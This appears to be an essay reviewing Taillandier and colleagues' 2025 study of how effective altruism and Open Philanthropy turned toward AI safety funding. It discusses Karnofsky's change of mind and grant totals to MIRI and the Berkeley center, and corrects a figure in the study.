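But transhumanist values do affect what Bostrom counts as a disaster. In *Existential Risks* he calls sudden extinctions "bangs". For example, people might ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it might kill them by turning the solar system into a calculating device. He also lists "crunches", in which human life continues but humanity permanently loses the chance to become posthuman. By this definition, a peaceful and healthy world that gave up radical enhancement forever would have suffered an existential disaster. Someone who is content for people to remain human has no reason to agree, but can still take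 the danger from AI seriously.

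## How does she explain effective altruism's turn to AI safety?

Effective altruists first became known for recommending cheap, well-tested ways to help poor people, such as mosquito nets. Many of their organisations later moved towards preventing disasters from AI. Taillandier and colleagues argue that the movement's priorities came out of disagreements among effective altruists about whose welfare matters most and what good giving looks like. They don't accept another explanation, that effective altruists gradually widened their moral concern. On that account, donors should help people in other countries, animals and people not yet born, because distance, species and time don't matter.

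### Ranking causes

The 2025 article combines three studies that its authors began separately and for different purposes. Vanderslott contributed 60 interviews on neglected tropical diseases, Stephens contributed 96 on meat grown from animal cells, and Taillandier contributed hers on transhumanism, effective altruism and AI. Comparing three causes is a good way to find habits the whole movement shares. But Vanderslott's original 55 interviewees were scientists, officials and charity workers, so she may have interviewed few effective altruists.

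Effective altruists usually rank causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness, which they call the ITN framework. For example, if the world spends $100 million on a disease that will kill a million people, and doubling that spending would prevent a tenth of the deaths, an extra $1 million would save roughly 1,000 lives. If the world spent only $10 million, and doubling that would still prevent a tenth of the deaths, the extra million would save about 10,000. Importance here is the million deaths, tractability is the tenth that a doubling would prevent, and neglectedness is how small the existing budget is.

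The arithmetic is easy once someone has supplied the numbers and decided what counts as one problem. Taillandier and her colleagues call this preparation philanthropic metric work, which means making and using the rankings, categories and estimates that guide giving. They consider it a form of worldmaking because the people who do it define which problems and people count as global concerns while building the tools to act on them.

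Campaigners adopted the label "neglected" in the early 2000s to win money for tropical diseases such as leprosy and dengue fever, which received less attention than HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. In 2015 Max Dalton, who later directed the Centre for Effective Altruism, classed the last three as neglected too, because they were still underfunded compared with other diseases. This made it easier to compare malaria nets with deworming pills, but it removed the distinction the campaigners had wanted to draw.

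Estimates for cultured meat were much less certain, because companies had hardly begun to make it. The Good Food Institute, a nonprofit that promotes cultured meat, projected that it could compete with ordinary meat in about a decade. Animal Charity Evaluators, a group with roots in effective altruism, thought "10–70 years might be more realistic". That range is too wide to be much use to a donor, but Animal Charity Evaluators still considered the work promising because cheap cultured meat could greatly reduce the demand for farmed animals.

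### Holden Karnofsky's change of mind

Much of the article's discussion of AI concerns Holden Karnofsky, a former hedge-fund manager who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007 and later ran Open Philanthropy. In 2011 he interviewed staff at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Karnofsky (2011) told them he agreed that an unfriendly AI was an existential risk and that a friendly one, if it came first, would be "astronomically beneficial", but he doubted that their group could help. He said his own intuitions deserved little weight because he knew so little about AI, but people who should know more mostly ignored the institute's arguments. He wanted it to prove itself with patents, publications or products, and suggested translation software as a harmless place to start. The staff replied that publishing general advances in AI could be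 dangerous.

Taillandier and colleagues describe this as Karnofsky's explanation of why he wouldn't recommend a grant, but the institute, which spent about $500,000 a year, wasn't yet asking for GiveWell's recommendation. Karnofsky was wondering what to tell its existing donors. He also rejected an argument he had heard from some of its supporters, that even a minute chance of success would justify a donation when the stakes were so high. The staff said they rejected it too. Karnofsky already accepted in 2011 that the benefit might be enormous, but its possible size wasn't enough to persuade him.

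In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, a personal document from 2016, he explained what had changed. In 2012 he had assumed that the right experts existed and kept quiet because they had strong objections. His best guess was that the objections concerned the difference between a "tool", which gives people information and leaves them to act, and an "agent", which pursues goals itself. In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on AI. He got the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in MIRI's worries but did not necessarily have definite reasons to dismiss them.

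When Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead it received a great deal of praise, Stuart Russell agreed there was a problem, and Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak. After hearing reports from a conference on the subject in early 2015, he decided the hidden objections he had imagined didn't exist. He concluded that no academic field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on these risks, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about them than Bostrom or MIRI's staff. In 2011 he had treated the shortage of expert support as a strong reason for doubt, but he now considered it very weak evidence.

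Taillandier and colleagues think the foundation relied mainly on "entrepreneurial intuition". They connect this with its "hits-based" approach, in which a funder accepts many failures in the hope of a few enormous successes. Karnofsky gives good evidence for their view when he compares his foundation to hedge funds and venture capital firms, where a change in the leaders' worldview can change the investments. He also says this kind of philanthropy unavoidably depends on judgment calls.

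But he also describes something closer to testing a hypothesis, since he predicted that experts had strong objections, looked for them and didn't find any. He had technical reasons too. Progress in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, made him think agents might be easier to build than tools. Deep learning made him less hopeful that people could see how an AI system worked. Taillandier and colleagues don't discuss these reasons, which makes his decision look more like a hunch than it was.

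But Karnofsky's test was fairly weak, because a researcher who finds an idea far-fetched may never bother to write a rebuttal, even if they have a good one. He also relied partly on what friends told him about their colleagues, and he acknowledges that his changing social circle influenced him, though he thinks only slightly.

Some of the people Taillandier interviewed gave moral reasons for entering or avoiding the field. One was the graduate student who joined after thinking about population ethics. A computer science professor said that "if I were a better person" he might spend more time on AI safety, but he expected that he would then lose his funding and support fewer students. He felt some duty both to work on the problem and to support the people in his laboratory. More money for AI safety would have made the choice easier, whatever he thought of the arguments.

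### Paying for a new field

Karnofsky believed that no field had the relevant expertise, so it made sense for Open Philanthropy to help create one. In August 2016 it funded the launch of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, led by Russell. Open Philanthropy's staff write in *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI 2016* (2016) that they hope a well-funded academic centre will make it easier for researchers to enter the field and will "solidify the place of this work" within machine learning. Russell had co-written one of the most widely used AI textbooks, so the foundation was backing someone with conventional credentials as well as the self-taught outsiders who feature in the article.

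The staff also recorded a 50 per cent chance that, two years later, the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of the foundation's technical advisers would think it had a reasonably good reputation. Taillandier and colleagues don't mention this forecast, but it is a clear example of metric work. The grant averaged about $1.1 million a year, so the foundation was providing more than half of the spending it hoped to see, and its own advisers would judge the center's reputation. Still, writing the forecast down was better than keeping it private, because people could check it later.

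In the same month, MIRI received its first grant from the foundation. MIRI (2016) called the $500,000 grant the largest it had received. Taillandier and colleagues say the foundation changed its mind about both AI safety and MIRI in 2015, which seems too early for its change of mind about MIRI. By early 2015 Karnofsky accepted that AI posed a risk, but Open Philanthropy arranged reviews of five of MIRI's best papers and still had "strong reservations" about its research when it made the grant. The grants then grew, and in 2020 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $7.7 million, an amount it set by combining the judgments of a committee. This supports the article's point that metrics can turn people's intuitions into figures.

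Taillandier and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy directed more than $270 million to AI safety research between 2016 and 2023, including $30 million to OpenAI, $211 million to the Berkeley center and $14 million to MIRI. The Berkeley figure is almost certainly wrong, since it would leave only about $15 million for everyone else. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* (2019) lists a launch grant of $5.6 million and a further $200,000 in 2019. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021) records a renewal of just under $12 million in 2021. These grants total about $17.7 million.

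Open Philanthropy also paid the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit, to work with the center. It gave the nonprofit $403,890 in 2017, partly for general costs, according to Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration* (2017). Later grants provided $250,000 for engineers, $705,000 for further joint work, $1.1 million for computing and $500,000 for interns. Even with these grants, the total is only about $20.7 million. The authors may have misplaced a decimal point, since $21.1 million would be close.

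The MIRI figure is about right. The institute received an initial $500,000, then $3.75 million in 2017, $150,000 in 2018, $2.65 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020, for a total of about $14.8 million. The article overstates the Berkeley center's funding tenfold, but this doesn't damage its main argument, which is about how funders made decisions.

### Did conflict cause the turn?

Taillandier and colleagues find two opposing ideals in effective altruism. One is decentralised and entrepreneurial, with donors making their own choices and backing bold technologies that could transform society. The other is technocratic, with experts guiding technology towards steady moral progress. Effective altruists try to follow both, which leads them to favour different investments. They tell ordinary donors that anyone can use the ITN framework to choose a cause, but they also pay universities to produce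 new experts.

The two ideals help describe the movement, but Open Philanthropy's decision doesn't fit either very well. The decision was entrepreneurial but not decentralised. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, set up the foundation, and Karnofsky says its process deliberately gave a few individuals major weight. One of its researchers told Taillandier there was "a little bit of a disconnect" between the movement's leaders, who were more interested in existential risk, and the rest of the community. This suggests a simpler explanation, that a few leaders changed their minds and had the money to act while other members objected. The article gives plenty of evidence that people disagreed, but much less of how their disagreements changed any particular grant.

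Longtermists explain the turn differently, saying that effective altruists kept the same principles but corrected their calculations. A fellow of the Future of Humanity Institute told Taillandier that the movement began with fairly precise estimates of the cost of saving a life, which made malaria and deworming look like the best options. Those options looked much less effective, the fellow said, once people added "astronomical" amounts of future welfare. Karnofsky gives a similar reason for later decisions in *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, where he says the foundation's longtermist team was making very large decisions about money and talent on the hypothesis that this could be the most important century.

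This explains why a convinced longtermist who expected powerful AI soon would choose AI safety, but it explains Open Philanthropy's original change of mind less well. Longtermism doesn't determine which cause to choose, and the philosopher William MacAskill, one of its main advocates, called it "compatible with any empirical view" about how to improve the distant future. Karnofsky also wasn't clearly a longtermist. In a published email conversation with two members of MIRI (Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser 2014), he acknowledged that GiveWell had been "tight-lipped and ambiguous" about the value of the far future because he found his own view hard to express. Two years later he attributed his change of mind mainly to what he had learned about experts, AI and the people in effective altruism.

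Taillandier and colleagues are therefore right that moral philosophy alone didn't produce the turn. But their emphasis on struggle can also mislead, because people who struggle over priorities are often arguing about evidence. Karnofsky changed his mind partly because he found some arguments better than he had expected.

The turn was also incomplete. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* (2026) cites an estimate that Open Philanthropy had spent about $336 million on AI safety by 2024, or 12 per cent of its giving. The foundation renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025) and then set aside $175 million for causes recommended by GiveWell in 2026. According to GiveWell, it based that decision partly on a new estimate of their cost-effectiveness. This fits easily with the account given by Taillandier and colleagues, who note the foundation's commitment to "worldview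 diversification", the practice of dividing money between different moral outlooks. A funder guided only by longtermist calculations would have no reason to divide its money this way.

### Forecasts and the production of ignorance

Taillandier returned to the role of experts in a May 2024 talk at Edinburgh, "AI Safety: Knowledge and Ignorance on the Verge of Catastrophe". In the abstract, she describes how specialists in the United States and Britain have done "boundary-work" since the 2010s. Sociologists use this term for how people decide what belongs in a field and who counts as an expert in it. She says AI safety experts redefine both AI research and ethics in this way, and that they produce "knowledge and ignorance about AI progress", partly by forecasting what machine learning systems will be able to do and how much computing power there will be.

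The 2025 article contains a possible example of experts producing ignorance. Staff at Open Philanthropy thought that neither surveys of experts nor projections from current progress could reliably predict breakthroughs in AI. If the usual experts can't predict them, an outsider's judgment deserves more attention than it otherwise would, so admitting ignorance can help someone claim authority. But Karnofsky may simply have been right that nobody was an expert. To show that the ignorance was produced, a historian would have to find forecasts or evidence that the specialists could have used but chose to disregard.

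Taillandier also lists three talks on related subjects: one on superintelligence and the future of democracy (2019), "What's Wrong with Longtermism?" (April 2023) and "Liberalism at the End of the World" (September 2024).

### AI safety in 2026

The professor who avoided AI safety considered it a "fringe" topic, and according to the article, people often enter the field even though it hurts their careers. Most of the interviews supporting this account predate ChatGPT, although Taillandier and her co-authors mention later developments, such as the British government's 2023 AI taskforce.

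The field has changed since those interviews. AI companies now do a growing share of safety research, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, so a foundation's intuitions probably matter less to the field than they did in 2016.

Taillandier's analysis applies better to people who give money to prevent human extinction than to engineers at AI companies. The donors still have to rely on forecasts and judgment, while an engineer can work on making a company's products safer without any opinion about population ethics. Effective altruists also disagree about how much attention AI deserves. In *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, Bouchard (2025) hoped that a financial crash in AI would lead to "soul-searching" in the movement. EA Funds, by contrast, was committing itself further to AI by August 2026. It was closing its Long-Term Future Fund, which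 had made more than 820 grants since 2017, and raising money for a new fund devoted to transformative AI.
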